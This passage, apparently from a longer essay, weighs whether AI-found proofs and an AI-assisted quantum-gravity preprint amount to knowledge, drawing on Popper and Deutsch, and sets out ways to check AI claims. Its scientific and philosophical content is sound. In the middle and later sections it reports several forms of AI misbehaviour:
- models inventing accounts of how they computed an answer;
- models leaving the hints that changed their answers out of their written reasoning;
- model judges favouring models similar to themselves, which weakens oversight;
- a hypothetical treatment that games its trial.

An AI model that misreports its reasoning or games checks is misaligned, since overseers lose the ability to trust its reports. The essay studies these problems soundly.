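Mathematicians had already argued in September about whether people learn anything from such proofs. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the million-dollar prize problems is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's agents found one that does, in which a suitable outside force makes the fluid's speed become infinite in a finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that the search took about 88 hours, and that writing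 and checking the proof in Lean took another 17.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports mathematicians' reactions two weeks later. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve, said the 166-page paper "is not written for humans".

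One reply is that two weeks is not long to read a paper of that length, and proofs written by people can also take a long time to work through. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, in fewer than 100 pages, and other mathematicians needed about three years to write it out in full. Researchers have also learned something from the new proof, since they now know which of the two possible answers is wrong. But Perelman could explain his ideas from the start, because he had thought of them. If the only author is a model that produced the argument for a checker, somebody has to ask for the explanation separately.

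On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes. Willison recounts that they had been working on the problem for almost a year before OpenAI's agents started, so their result is little evidence of how much anyone learned from reading OpenAI's proof.

### Whether an unread proof explains anything

On Popper's account of World 3, the Lean files contained objective knowledge on the day they were released, just as his logarithm tables did. People can also criticize the files line by line, which they can't do with a network's weights. If the files contain an explanation, it was there before Rubinstein or anyone else found it, as E = mc² was in special relativity.

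But this doesn't establish that there is an explanation. Anyone can prove that the first 1,000 odd numbers add up to 1,000,000 by doing the addition. Like Alpöge's counterexample, this proof is rigid, since changing any number spoils the total, but it doesn't show why the answer is a square. The answer is a square because adding a border of 2k − 1 tiles along two edges turns a square of side k − 1 into a square of side k, and 2k − 1 is the kth odd number. The same explanation works for the first 1,001 odd numbers, which the addition doesn't cover. Every valid formal proof is rigid in the way the addition is, since the kernel rejects it if a step no longer follows. So Deutsch can't mean this kind of rigidity by "hard to vary".

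The original release did badly if we ask instead whether the explanation needs each detail. Even Sernau's longer edition has less than 2 per cent as many lines. Some of the reduction may only be tidier code, but it suggests that the proof didn't need most of the original 17 million lines. Cutting them was a form of criticism, and the model took part in it. The shorter proof is harder to vary and therefore more likely to show why the theorem is true.

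In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people to understand and think clearly about mathematics, and that theorems are a means to this. He would have said that the question about the files misses the point of mathematics. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, by having a computer go through nearly 2,000 cases, many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought few of them doubted the result, but they wanted to understand it as well. He also blamed himself for giving other mathematicians answers without the way of thinking that led to them. In the 1970s he proved so many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that others left the field, although he didn't think he had exhausted it. David Bessis's book *Mathematica* likewise treats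 the written proof as secondary to the intuition that mathematicians build up by working on it.

Thurston and Popper can both be right, because Thurston's view is about what mathematics is for and Popper's is about where knowledge exists. Thurston's view does show that an unread proof doesn't help people with the next problem. They can't apply the idea behind the ceiling elsewhere until they know what it is, unless they leave that to a model too. Zador attributes understanding to compression, since a theory small enough to run in one's head feels understood and a larger one doesn't. That describes the feeling fairly well, but what fits in a head depends on the person and on how well somebody has organised the material. His comparison of an unreadable proof to a prediction without understanding is weaker, because the network's orbit predictions came without reasons, whereas every step of the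 Riemann proof can be inspected.

A better way to judge whether a text holds an explanation is by how much work it leaves the reader. We shouldn't credit Borges's library with the explanations in it, because it saves the reader no work. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but with the Lean files, and models to help read them, they needed only days to work out how the theorem follows from the ceiling. The files must therefore have supplied most of what that part of the explanation required. Nobody can yet say whether they also explain the ceiling itself. If its 13 hypotheses turn out to follow from a few ideas that a number theorist can state and use on other problems, then the code did contain the explanation. But they may depend on a long series of unrelated estimates, in which case the code proved the Riemann hypothesis without fully explaining why it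 is true.

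## The quantum gravity test and the preprint of November 2026

Sam Altman chose the problem of quantum gravity when he asked David Deutsch what would convince him that a language model could think. Mathematicians used Lean to confirm in a day that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was valid, but physicists have no comparable way to settle whether a theory of quantum gravity is right.

### What Altman asked

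General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, while quantum theory describes matter and the other forces. Physicists have tried for about a century to combine the two in a theory of quantum gravity. At a meeting in Berlin in September 2025, Altman imagined that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had chosen this one, though it "still just looked like a language model output". According to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, Deutsch agreed that this would be a definitive test.

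Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity and still be poor at other subjects. Deutsch's disputed idea of the universal explainer rules out such a model.

His agreement seems to conflict with his view that no test of behaviour can identify an AGI, but the program's story is meant to provide evidence that such tests lack. The Decoder quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story". A theory alone could have come from the training data or the user. A true account of what the program tried, and why it gave up some of its ideas, would show where the theory came from.

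Deutsch regards choosing the problem as part of the thinking. Einstein noticed that Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, whereas special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Nobody had assigned him this problem. By recognizing that the conflict was serious, he also learned that any new theory of gravity would have to remove the instant action.

### Checking a story told afterwards

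A model that has read thousands of scientists' memoirs can write a convincing story about how it reached any result, including one it copied. People also tell such stories. In 1890 the chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream of a snake biting its own tail had given him the ring structure of benzene, which he had published 25 years earlier. Historians still disagree about whether to believe him.

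Researchers can compare a model's account of how it reached an answer with what happens inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, an explanation it had learned separately from its own way of adding.

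The working that a model writes before it answers is better evidence, but it can also leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. These models are now old, and a multiple-choice question needs little written working. In a long derivation, a model has to write down intermediate results to use them later, so its working should be a more reliable record of how it reached a result than of why it chose one direction over another.

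Later in 2025 Lindsey tested whether models can detect their own internal states. He added the activity pattern for a concept to a model's network and asked the model whether it detected anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. That rate is too high to dismiss as luck, but it is far too low for us to rely on a model's account of why it did something.

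So GPT-8's story would need outside evidence. Historians check Einstein's recollections against a notebook he kept in Zurich while he was looking for his equations. The equivalent for a model is a complete log of what it read and wrote. Researchers could also rerun the discovery, which historians can't do. Suppose that, in GPT-8's story, the decisive idea came from a certain paper on black holes. If copies that never saw the paper reached the theory just as often, that part of the story would be wrong. This test applies Deutsch's hard-to-vary criterion to the story.

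The same method can test why the model chose its problem. Researchers could give many copies of the model free time and a library, without mentioning quantum gravity, and see what they chose to work on. If the model said it chose quantum gravity because two theories conflict, copies whose library didn't contain that conflict should choose something else. But if the log began with a user asking for a theory of quantum gravity, that request would mostly explain why the model worked on it.

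### A theory built on light cones

A preprint published on 25 November 2026 brought the question closer to a real case. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a quantum theory of gravity for spacetime without matter, developed with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the preprint is 83 pages long and that its only author, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, is a physicist at Stanford who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team.

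Physicists usually start from a fixed spacetime and treat gravity as small ripples on it, whose quanta they call gravitons. They calculate what gravitons do as a series of corrections in powers of Newton's constant G. Some of these corrections are infinite, and no finite number of adjustments to the theory removes them all.

Chandrasekaran starts with a region called a causal diamond instead of a fixed spacetime. The diamond contains every event that a signal could pass through on its way from one chosen event to a later one, and two light cones enclose it. Einstein's equations constrain the gravitational field on these cones, so he first solves the constraints and keeps only the data that remain free. He then turns these data into quantum quantities and joins neighbouring diamonds to describe larger regions.

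From this he derives a finite probability amplitude (the number from which quantum theory calculates a probability) for a pair of gravitons appearing and disappearing. If he expands in powers of G before adding up the contributions, the answer is infinite. A simple integral behaves in the same way:

∫₁^∞ dx / [x(1 + gx)] = ln(1 + 1/g)

For g = 0.01 this is about 4.6. But if we expand the fraction in powers of g first, the leading term is 1/x, and its integral from 1 to infinity is infinite. The expansion produces this infinity, and Chandrasekaran argues that at least some of the infinities in gravity arise the same way.

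He also argues that a diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states, so its area can take only certain separate values. For a large black hole that doesn't rotate, he obtains the entropy

S ≈ s + (106/45) ln s

where s is a quarter of the horizon's area in the natural units of quantum gravity. The first term is the formula that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found in the 1970s, and Ashoke Sen had already calculated the second by another method. The agreement is a useful check on the algebra. It is weak evidence for the new theory, though, because both calculations use the same expression for how gravitons respond to curvature. Finally, Chandrasekaran recovers Einstein's equations, with their first quantum correction, for states that resemble a classical spacetime.

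### Who did what

Chandrasekaran describes the model's part in one sentence of the acknowledgements. He writes that "several of the calculations and proofs" came out of months of exchanges with GPT-6 Astra, which used about 400 million tokens. He doesn't say which ones, or credit the model with the central idea.

Some evidence suggests that the approach came from physicists. Chandrasekaran had already worked on algebras of observables in gravity, including in a 2023 paper with Edward Witten and others. In July 2026, *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces* (Ciambelli and Klinger, 2026) described a similar plan to quantise each light-like surface separately and then glue the surfaces together at their shared corner. Astra may still have supplied an important step. The log of those 400 million tokens could settle the matter. It is too long for a person to read, but a program could search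 it for where each main idea first appears.

### Oppenheim's three checks

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, published a critique the next day, *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (Oppenheim, 2026). He calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but says the paper "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". Oppenheim has a rival theory, in which spacetime isn't quantum, so he is hardly neutral, though on Popper's account of public criticism that doesn't matter much.

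One of his arguments concerns the whole strategy of taking a classical theory and turning its quantities into quantum ones. A particle's position x and momentum p are ordinary numbers in classical physics, so xp and px are equal. In quantum theory they differ by iħ, where ħ is Planck's constant. The classical quantity x²p² could therefore become xp²x or the average of x²p² and p²x², and

(x²p² + p²x²)/2 = xp²x − ħ²

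These are two different quantum theories with the same classical limit, so the classical theory doesn't determine which to use. Gravity involves far more such choices. Oppenheim also expects that solving the restrictions before quantising, as Chandrasekaran does, will give a different theory from quantising first.

He proposes three quick checks for any candidate theory, and thinks this one fails all of them:

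- It should give the entropy of a black hole by counting its microscopic states. Oppenheim finds that Chandrasekaran uses an older, indirect argument instead, which depends on the number of states being finite.
- Its predictions should not depend on how physicists label the points of spacetime. Chandrasekaran assumes this as an axiom, and Oppenheim sees no demonstration that any theory satisfies the axioms.
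- It should reduce to general relativity when quantum effects are small. According to Oppenheim, the argument for this uses an operator, the Hamiltonian, that Chandrasekaran never constructs.

Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and compare the paper with each. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. He acknowledges the irony of having Anthropic's model review work done with OpenAI's, and says he hasn't checked every detail. The tally is less useful than his specific objections, because a theory can legitimately avoid an old obstacle.

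Chandrasekaran concedes some of this in the third version of the preprint. Discussing open questions, he grants that the ordering of quantum quantities could affect which states he counts. He also compares solving the restrictions first with imposing them afterwards. The two approaches agree for one simple symmetry, and he leaves the general case open.

In *Jonathan Oppenheim, experto en gravedad cuántica, advierte sobre el supuesto avance* ("Jonathan Oppenheim, an expert in quantum gravity, warns about the supposed breakthrough"), published on 6 December, Campos Ortiz (2026) quoted Oppenheim as calling the supposed breakthrough "a false claim". That is fair if the claim is that somebody has solved quantum gravity. His arguments show that important steps are missing, but not that the theory is wrong.

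### A count that assumes its answer

The most detailed criticism so far is Mogni's (2026) *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, dated 29 November, which examines the two steps by which Chandrasekaran concludes that the number of states is finite.

The first step uses a kind of clock that measures how long light takes to travel along the edge of the diamond to the corner where the two cones meet. Gravitational waves delay the light, so a limit on the clock's reading limits both the size of the diamond and the waves inside it. But under the uncertainty principle, the waves can't vanish, and Mogni shows that their minimum effect grows as finer detail is included. With N test patterns along a ray, the lower bound grows like N², so ten times as many patterns raise it a hundredfold. The smallest possible reading eventually exceeds any limit, so no states are left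 to count.

Mogni proves this only for an approximation in which the waves are weak ripples on a round background. Chandrasekaran's evidence that some states survive is also limited because he made his estimates at a fixed level of detail. The order of the two limits matters, as it does for the fraction N/(L + N), which goes to 0 if L grows while N stays fixed, but goes to 1 for any value of L if N grows first.

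The obvious repair is to subtract the minimum fluctuations. But the area was bounded because waves only delay the light, and the repaired clock can lose this property. In its simplest version, infinitely many states also fit below any limit above the minimum reading.

The second step adds up a contribution from every state. Each contribution is at most 1 and at least some fixed positive number c, so if there are d states, the total T satisfies

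cd ≤ T ≤ d

T is therefore finite exactly when d is, so anyone who assumes that T is finite has assumed what the argument was supposed to prove. Oppenheim had made the same objection in one sentence, and Mogni turned it into an inequality that a student can check.

This is criticism in Popper's full sense, because it identifies the step that fails and what would repair it. Mogni conjectures that the full theory has no states with a finite delay, and adds that a single counterexample would disprove this. In the third version of the preprint, Chandrasekaran still says that a rigorous proof about the clock "remains to be done". Until someone supplies that proof and an independent reason for T to be finite, his results about separate values of area and the entropy of black holes lack a foundation.

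### What a proof checker could not settle

Oppenheim writes that physics has nothing like Lean, but parts of this dispute are pure mathematics. In principle, someone could state and prove in Lean whether the clock leaves any states and whether their number is finite. Other work on gravity with AI is easier still to check. In March, OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) announced that physicists using GPT-5.2 Pro had found that a class of graviton interactions long assumed to be impossible can happen under certain conditions. Other physicists can repeat this calculation because it is within an accepted framework.

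A formal proof that Chandrasekaran's theory is consistent would be a major achievement, but it wouldn't show that spacetime obeys the theory. Newton's theory of gravity is consistent, yet spacetime doesn't obey it. Experiments are unlikely to decide the question soon. For a black hole with the mass of the sun, the first term of the entropy formula is about 10⁷⁷ and the second is about 418, so no measurement could detect the second term's contribution. Particle accelerators would need about a million billion times more energy to reach the scale where quantum gravity should dominate. Physicists have proposed laboratory experiments to test whether gravity alone can entangle two small masses, meaning link their quantum states. A positive result would count against Oppenheim's theory, but most quantum theories of gravity predict it, so it wouldn't favor Chandrasekaran's over the others that do.

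For now, physicists have to rely on the parts of Popper's testing procedure that need no experiment. Chandrasekaran names one further test, calculating how likely two gravitons are to scatter at right angles. He has written a formula for this but has not evaluated it.

Chandrasekaran also asks the question that would matter most to Deutsch, which is whether the theory's basic principles allow only one version of it. Two versions could both give finite answers and the same classical limit, yet predict different probabilities for the same measurement. If the principles allow only one, the theory is hard to vary. Otherwise, he has chosen some of its details for convenience, and a different choice would have fitted everything physicists know equally well.

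### How the preprint does on Altman's test

The preprint meets only a small part of the test. A model helped to produce a candidate theory that experts thought worth criticising in detail, and they found specific gaps in it within days. But nobody has shown that the theory solves quantum gravity. The model hasn't given a story of the discovery, and the paper doesn't include the log that readers could use to check one. As far as the paper shows, Chandrasekaran chose the problem, so the model's ability to choose a problem, which Deutsch cares about most, wasn't tested.

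This also reveals a weakness in the test, since a model could create explanatory knowledge without passing it. Suppose a physicist asked GPT-8 for a theory of quantum gravity, and it produced one that passed every check and explained why spacetime behaves as it does. The true story of how it found the theory would begin with the physicist's request, so GPT-8 would fail the part of the test about choosing its own problem. By Deutsch's definition, it would still have created explanatory knowledge. Passing Altman's test might, however, show that a model thinks as people do.

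## What this means for trusting claims made by AI

Deutsch asks how a model arrived at a theory because he wants to know whether the model thinks. That history matters less when deciding whether to believe the theory. In the lecture *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance* (1960), Popper argued that knowledge has all kinds of sources but none has authority. On this view, people should judge a claim by how it stands up to criticism, whether it came from a professor or a language model.

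### Checking the claim instead of its origin

Popper imagined a reader who doubts a report in *The Times* that the Prime Minister is returning to London early. If the reader asked for the source, the editor might mention a telephone call from his office. The reader would then have to ask who took the call and how they knew the voice was genuine, and each answer would raise more questions. It is much easier to ring a friend in the Prime Minister's office and ask whether the report is true. Popper therefore proposed replacing the question of which sources are best with "How can we hope to detect and eliminate error?"

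By this standard, the fact that a language model made a claim is a poor reason to accept or reject it, however advanced the model. Anyone who dismissed the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture because Claude found it would have been wrong, and could have checked it with some arithmetic. Users who ran the AI CUDA Engineer's programs did not get the enormous speed-ups that a well-known company had announced, so believing the claim because of the company's reputation would also have been a mistake.

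Popper also warned in the lecture that clarity is no sign of truth, though confusion may be a sign of error. People's writing often shows when they don't understand their subject, but language models can write clearly about things they have got wrong. According to OpenAI (2026), Terence Tao said in March 2026 that AI can produce mathematical arguments that look polished but hide the weak step.

Popper made an exception for history, because nobody can repeat a past event and historians have to compare documents. Many everyday questions to chatbots are historical in this sense, such as what a court decided or what a study found. To check the answers, readers have to go back to the source, and any source the model names is only a suggestion about where to look.

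Popper also thought that every suggestion is welcome, which was easier to put into practice when people had to write the suggestions themselves. Wen Ting (2026), in *陶哲轩：数学2.0时代已至* ("Terence Tao: The era of Math 2.0 has arrived"), counts 722 papers in OpenAI's October release. At a week per paper, one mathematician would need almost 14 years to read them. In *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (2026), Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, describes her suggestion that peer reviewers concentrate on papers that don't appear to be largely the work of AI. Popper's rule against judging claims by their origin is about deciding whether they are true. Reviewers also have to decide how to spend their time, and using a paper's origin for that is reasonable as long as nobody treats an unread paper as refuted.

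### Salmon's objection

Popper said that a claim's corroboration, its record of surviving tests, implies nothing about the future. The philosopher Wesley Salmon asked why, in that case, anyone should act on a corroborated claim. In *Rational Prediction*, Salmon (1981) pointed out that infinitely many theories fit any set of observations. One theory might be that a drug is safe, and another that it is safe until the end of this year and poisonous afterwards. Both fit every test so far, but a patient who has to take the drug next January needs to choose between them.

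Popper answered that we should prefer the best-tested theory but not rely on any theory, since none has been shown to be true. We have to choose somehow, and he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. His colleague John Watkins added that a person who has to choose has nothing else to go on. Salmon replied that such a person could also toss a coin, or count the letters in each theory and pick the shorter one. He argued that if no method has a rational basis, Popper's answer would equally defend acting on fortune cookies, because nothing would be more rational than that either.

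Salmon also examined Popper's claim that corroboration has no bearing on the future. He granted that a report of past tests predicts nothing. But Popper combined the report with a rule to act on the best-corroborated theory, and that rule determines which predictions people use. Salmon compared it to a sign that reads "No smoking, please", which predicts nothing but affects whether people will smoke. He thought the rule needed a defence and that Popper had not given one.

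David Miller, a strict Popperian, accepts that no such defence exists but thinks nobody needs one. In *Critical Rationalism* (1994) he argues that people who act on a prediction want it to be true, and that a justification would not make it any truer. In his view, people test theories to get rid of false ones, and they act on the survivor because they have found something wrong with its rivals and nothing wrong with it. His position is consistent, but it doesn't help the patient much, because no test has found anything wrong with the theory that the drug will turn poisonous.

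Deutsch's reply does help. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) he considers a theory of gravity that agrees with the usual one except that a particular person who jumps from a great height will float. The exception is unexplained, and it spoils the usual theory's explanation. Similarly, a theory that a drug will become poisonous on 1 January needs a mechanism that responds to the date, and it doesn't include one. A patient can therefore reject the theory by argument, without waiting for a test.

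So Deutsch can say which of the surviving theories to act on, which the "best tested" criterion alone can't settle. But he hasn't shown that the world will continue to fit good explanations. Salmon suspected that Popper was assuming something like this, because Popper was a realist and believed that the world has regularities. *Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010) replies that realism is also a conjecture, to be kept for as long as it withstands criticism. That fairly states Popper's position, though it would not satisfy anyone who wanted a guarantee. Believers in induction can't offer one either, since they would have to argue that induction will work in future because it has worked in the past.

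*The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* (Norton, 2024) argues that Popper's project was bound to fail because science cannot do without induction. Norton blames philosophers for failing to account for induction's success, and proposes that facts about each subject, rather than a universal rule, justify an inductive inference. In an example he often uses, chemists who have melted one sample of bismuth at 271 °C can expect other samples to melt at the same temperature, because all samples of an element share such properties. They can't generalize this way from one piece of wax, because waxes are mixtures. A Popperian would say that the prediction about bismuth follows from a conjectured explanation of what elements are. The two sides disagree about whether evidence supports a prediction, but both would tell someone who has to act on a tested claim to ask why the next case should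 be like the ones already tested.

### A good track record

A more popular view, called reliabilism, is that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if nobody can say how the process works. Claus Beisbart applies this view to AI in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Beisbart discusses AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of these predictions are very accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that we are therefore justified in believing that the next one will be true, or at least an excellent approximation.

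People judge calculators and weather forecasts by their track records, and it would be odd to ignore AlphaFold's. Popper could accommodate that record by treating "AlphaFold is accurate for proteins of this kind" as a conjecture that has passed many severe tests. The two approaches differ when somebody asks about a new kind of protein. Biologists can't tell from the overall success rate whether it applies there, so they have to look for a reason why the program might fail.

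This problem is very common with language models. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 test questions correctly, getting all 90 easy ones and five of the ten hard ones right. People who already know the answers to the easy questions will only ask it the hard ones, and for them it is right half the time. A model's good record in one subject can also be a poor guide to its performance in another. In the slides for *Math 2.0* (2026), a public lecture at Caltech, Tao calls AI's performance extremely jagged and says it is much weaker on tasks that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data. AI's proofs from that year are therefore poor evidence of the quality of a model's advice about a marriage or a business.

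Some philosophers think that even perfect reliability is not enough for knowledge. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that language models are reliable in the way a good reference book is, but that knowledge also requires someone who understands the reasons for a claim. Hila fears that people who can easily get correct answers will stop trying to understand them. The fear may be justified, but Hila's premise that models transmit information whose basis people have already established is out of date, because nobody had established the unit distance result before a model proved it.

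### Three critics with one blind spot

Since a single check can miss an error, people often use several. Suppose that each critic misses a certain kind of error 10 per cent of the time. If three critics work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that half of each critic's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. Five per cent of the time, none of them can see the error. The rest of the time, each critic misses it with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, which keeps each one's total at 10 per cent. The chance that all three miss it is then

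0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5 per cent, which is 50 times higher than before.

Adding more critics of the same kind hardly helps, because even a hundred of them would all miss the error 5 per cent of the time. A fourth critic whose misses are independent of those of the first three helps more, even if it is much worse than they are and misses 30 per cent of errors. The chance that all four miss the error falls to 0.0501 × 0.3, or 1.5 per cent.

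Hume wrote that we believe Caesar was killed in the Senate house on the ides of March because historians unanimously say so. Popper replied that their agreement is worth little if they all relied on one false source. Agreement among language models may be worth little for the same reason, since developers train them on much of the same text.

Two studies from 2025 measured how far models share their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one public set of results, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong answers would agree 33 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines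 AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

Some of this agreement has causes other than shared training. Some wrong options are more tempting, and people fall for them too. Sometimes the answer key is wrong, so good models agree on a right answer that is marked as an error. Both studies also used models that are now old. Still, they give little reason to treat a second company's chatbot as an independent check, although asking one can help somewhat, as mixing models did in Carro and colleagues' panels.

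The best way to make checks independent is to use different methods. Lean's kernel isn't trained on the literature, so it can't inherit a common misconception from it. A liver cell's response to a drug doesn't depend on which drug the textbooks favour. These checks also miss some errors, but there is no reason to expect them to miss the same ones.

### A cancer treatment that nobody understands

A result may pass independent checks without anyone knowing why it holds. Tao raised this problem in his Caltech lecture on 9 October 2026. In his thought experiment, as Wen Ting describes it, someone asks an advanced AI for a cancer treatment that can pass a phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually comes before approval. The AI returns a mixture of unknown chemicals. A model predicts that the mixture will kill cancer cells, Lean verifies the reasoning, and the mixture passes the trial. But nobody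 knows how the AI found it, or whether it is a real treatment or exploits a loophole in the trial. Tao asks whether you would want at least one expert to understand how the treatment works, or how the AI arrived at it, before the injection.

According to Hullman, critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would welcome it. They are right about the patient, and doctors have often used treatments that no one could explain. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. The evidence that counts comes from the trial, which tests the mixture on people. The Lean certificate adds little, because it shows only that the prediction follows from a model of the disease, and that model could be wrong.

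But a trial can miss rare harms. Suppose 300 patients receive the mixture and it causes a fatal reaction in one person in 1,000. The chance that none of the 300 has the reaction is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent. A patient who would otherwise die within months can reasonably ignore a one-in-1,000 risk. But if doctors gave the same mixture to a million healthy people to prevent cancer, it would kill about 1,000 of them.

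Knowing how a drug works helps people find such dangers. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Researchers studying how such drugs work had already pointed out in 1999 that the drugs suppress a substance that helps prevent blood clots. So a patient may be right to take Tao's treatment today, but doctors would still have good reason to find out how it works before offering it more widely.

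### Who answers for a claim

Hullman thinks that people who defend understanding lose the argument when they treat it as separate from the cure. *Science After Super Intelligence*, by Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer (Nautilus, 2026), comes close to doing this when it compares science to the marathon, which people still run even though cars are faster. That may be a good reason to keep doing science, but it gives a patient no reason to care whether anyone understands the medicine.

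Hullman's own argument is about accountability, by which she means being answerable for a claim. This includes being able to say what the claim rests on and to respond when somebody challenges it. If a paper's listed authors can't explain its claims, there is nobody to consult when those claims fail. She blames the neglect of accountability on the "value-free ideal", the view that only evidence and logic, not ethical or social values, should count in judging what the evidence shows. On that view, it doesn't matter who makes a claim as long as the right procedure has confirmed it. Hullman thinks this leads people to mistake verified results for knowledge.

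The title of her essay conflicts with Popper's idea of objective knowledge, under which a checked proof in a file is knowledge even if nobody can explain it. Popper would also have said that people can criticize a proof without its author's help. Euclid died over 2,000 years ago, and mathematicians have since found gaps in his proofs. A model can also answer questions about its own proof, but it may invent the answers, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described how it adds.

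Hullman's argument is stronger when somebody has to act on the claim, because a file can't withdraw a drug, warn the patients who took it or change the next trial. In the same lecture, Popper adopted Kant's principle that a person who receives a command from an authority must still judge whether obeying it is moral, and remains responsible for the decision. A doctor who prescribes a treatment because an AI recommended it has the same responsibility. The doctor doesn't need to be able to derive the treatment, but should know which tests it has passed, what those tests could have missed and when to stop it.

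### Claims that an AI made a discovery

The claim that a result is true is separate from the claim that an AI discovered it, and the second is often harder to check. In January 2026, the MIT mathematician Elchanan Mossel argued in *The Refutability Gap* that many claims of AI discovery fail Popper's requirement that a scientific claim be open to refutation. He gives several reasons. Outsiders can't search the training data to see whether a finding is new. Companies keep updating their models, so nobody can repeat the experiment. Reports leave out failed attempts and the conversations in which a person may have supplied the main idea, and they don't show what would have happened without the model.

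By Popper's logic, no number of failures could refute the claim "Language models can make discoveries", because it is an existence claim, like "Unicorns exist". A refutable claim has to specify a model, a list of problems chosen in advance and a success rate. DeepMind's report on AlphaProof Nexus allows this kind of test because it gives both the number of Erdős problems attempted (353) and the number solved (nine). Those results would have refuted a prediction that the system would solve a tenth of the problems.

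Mossel's point about novelty is weaker for famous problems. The claim that nobody had published a proof before is universal, so one earlier publication would refute it, and mathematicians can search the literature for one even if they can't search the training data. The missing conversations are a more serious obstacle, as they are for Chandrasekaran's theory of gravity. But none of this affects whether a result is true, so the map that refuted the Jacobian conjecture would still refute it even if a person had dictated it to Claude.

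Unreported failures can make reported results less trustworthy. According to Wen Ting, Tao illustrated the problem with the well-known picture of bullet holes in returning warplanes, which shows no holes where a hit would have brought the plane down. He called for AI companies to report failures and computing costs as well as successes. Suppose that expert readers wrongly accept one false proof in 100. If a lab gives them ten true proofs and ten false ones, they will probably catch all the false ones. If it gives them ten true proofs and 1,000 false ones, they will accept about ten of the false ones, so about half of the proofs they accept will be wrong. A proof checker such as Lean largely removes this problem, but no similar checker exists for most claims outside mathematics.

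### What to ask of a proof, a program, an experiment and an explanation

The main question about a formal proof is what exactly it proves, since a checker can't tell whether the statement means what readers think it means. Yang (2026), in *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, imagines an AI that plans public services for several districts, with a checked proof that no permitted plan costs less. Residents of some districts object that they would wait far too long. The proof is valid, but the requirements had no limit on waiting times. The residents can ask for one, and then for a new plan and proof. If a proof has no formal version, it also matters who has read it and whether they looked for mistakes or only for the main idea.

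How far test results justify trusting a program depends on who wrote the tests and whether the model could see them while it was working. A program that has passed 300 tests, drawn at random from the cases it will meet in real use, probably fails less than 1 per cent of the time, because a program that failed 1 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. That may be good enough for sorting holiday photographs, but it would allow thousands of failures a day in a payment system that handles a million daily transactions. The calculation also assumes that nobody selected the program for passing those same tests.

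The result that would count against an experimental claim should be stated before the experiment. The number of other hypotheses the system tried also matters. If it independently tests 20 false hypotheses, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Repeating the experiment in another laboratory, with different equipment and people who would be happy to find a mistake, tests the claim better than having another model reanalyse the same data.

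Chatbots often give explanations with no proof, test or experiment behind them, such as a reason why a company's shares fell yesterday. A reader can apply Deutsch's criterion by opening a new conversation and asking why the shares rose. If the model explains the rise as smoothly as it explained the fall, neither explanation is worth much, because the details didn't depend on what happened. If the answer instead includes the correction that the shares fell, and identifies something that would have been different had they risen, the reader has a claim to check.
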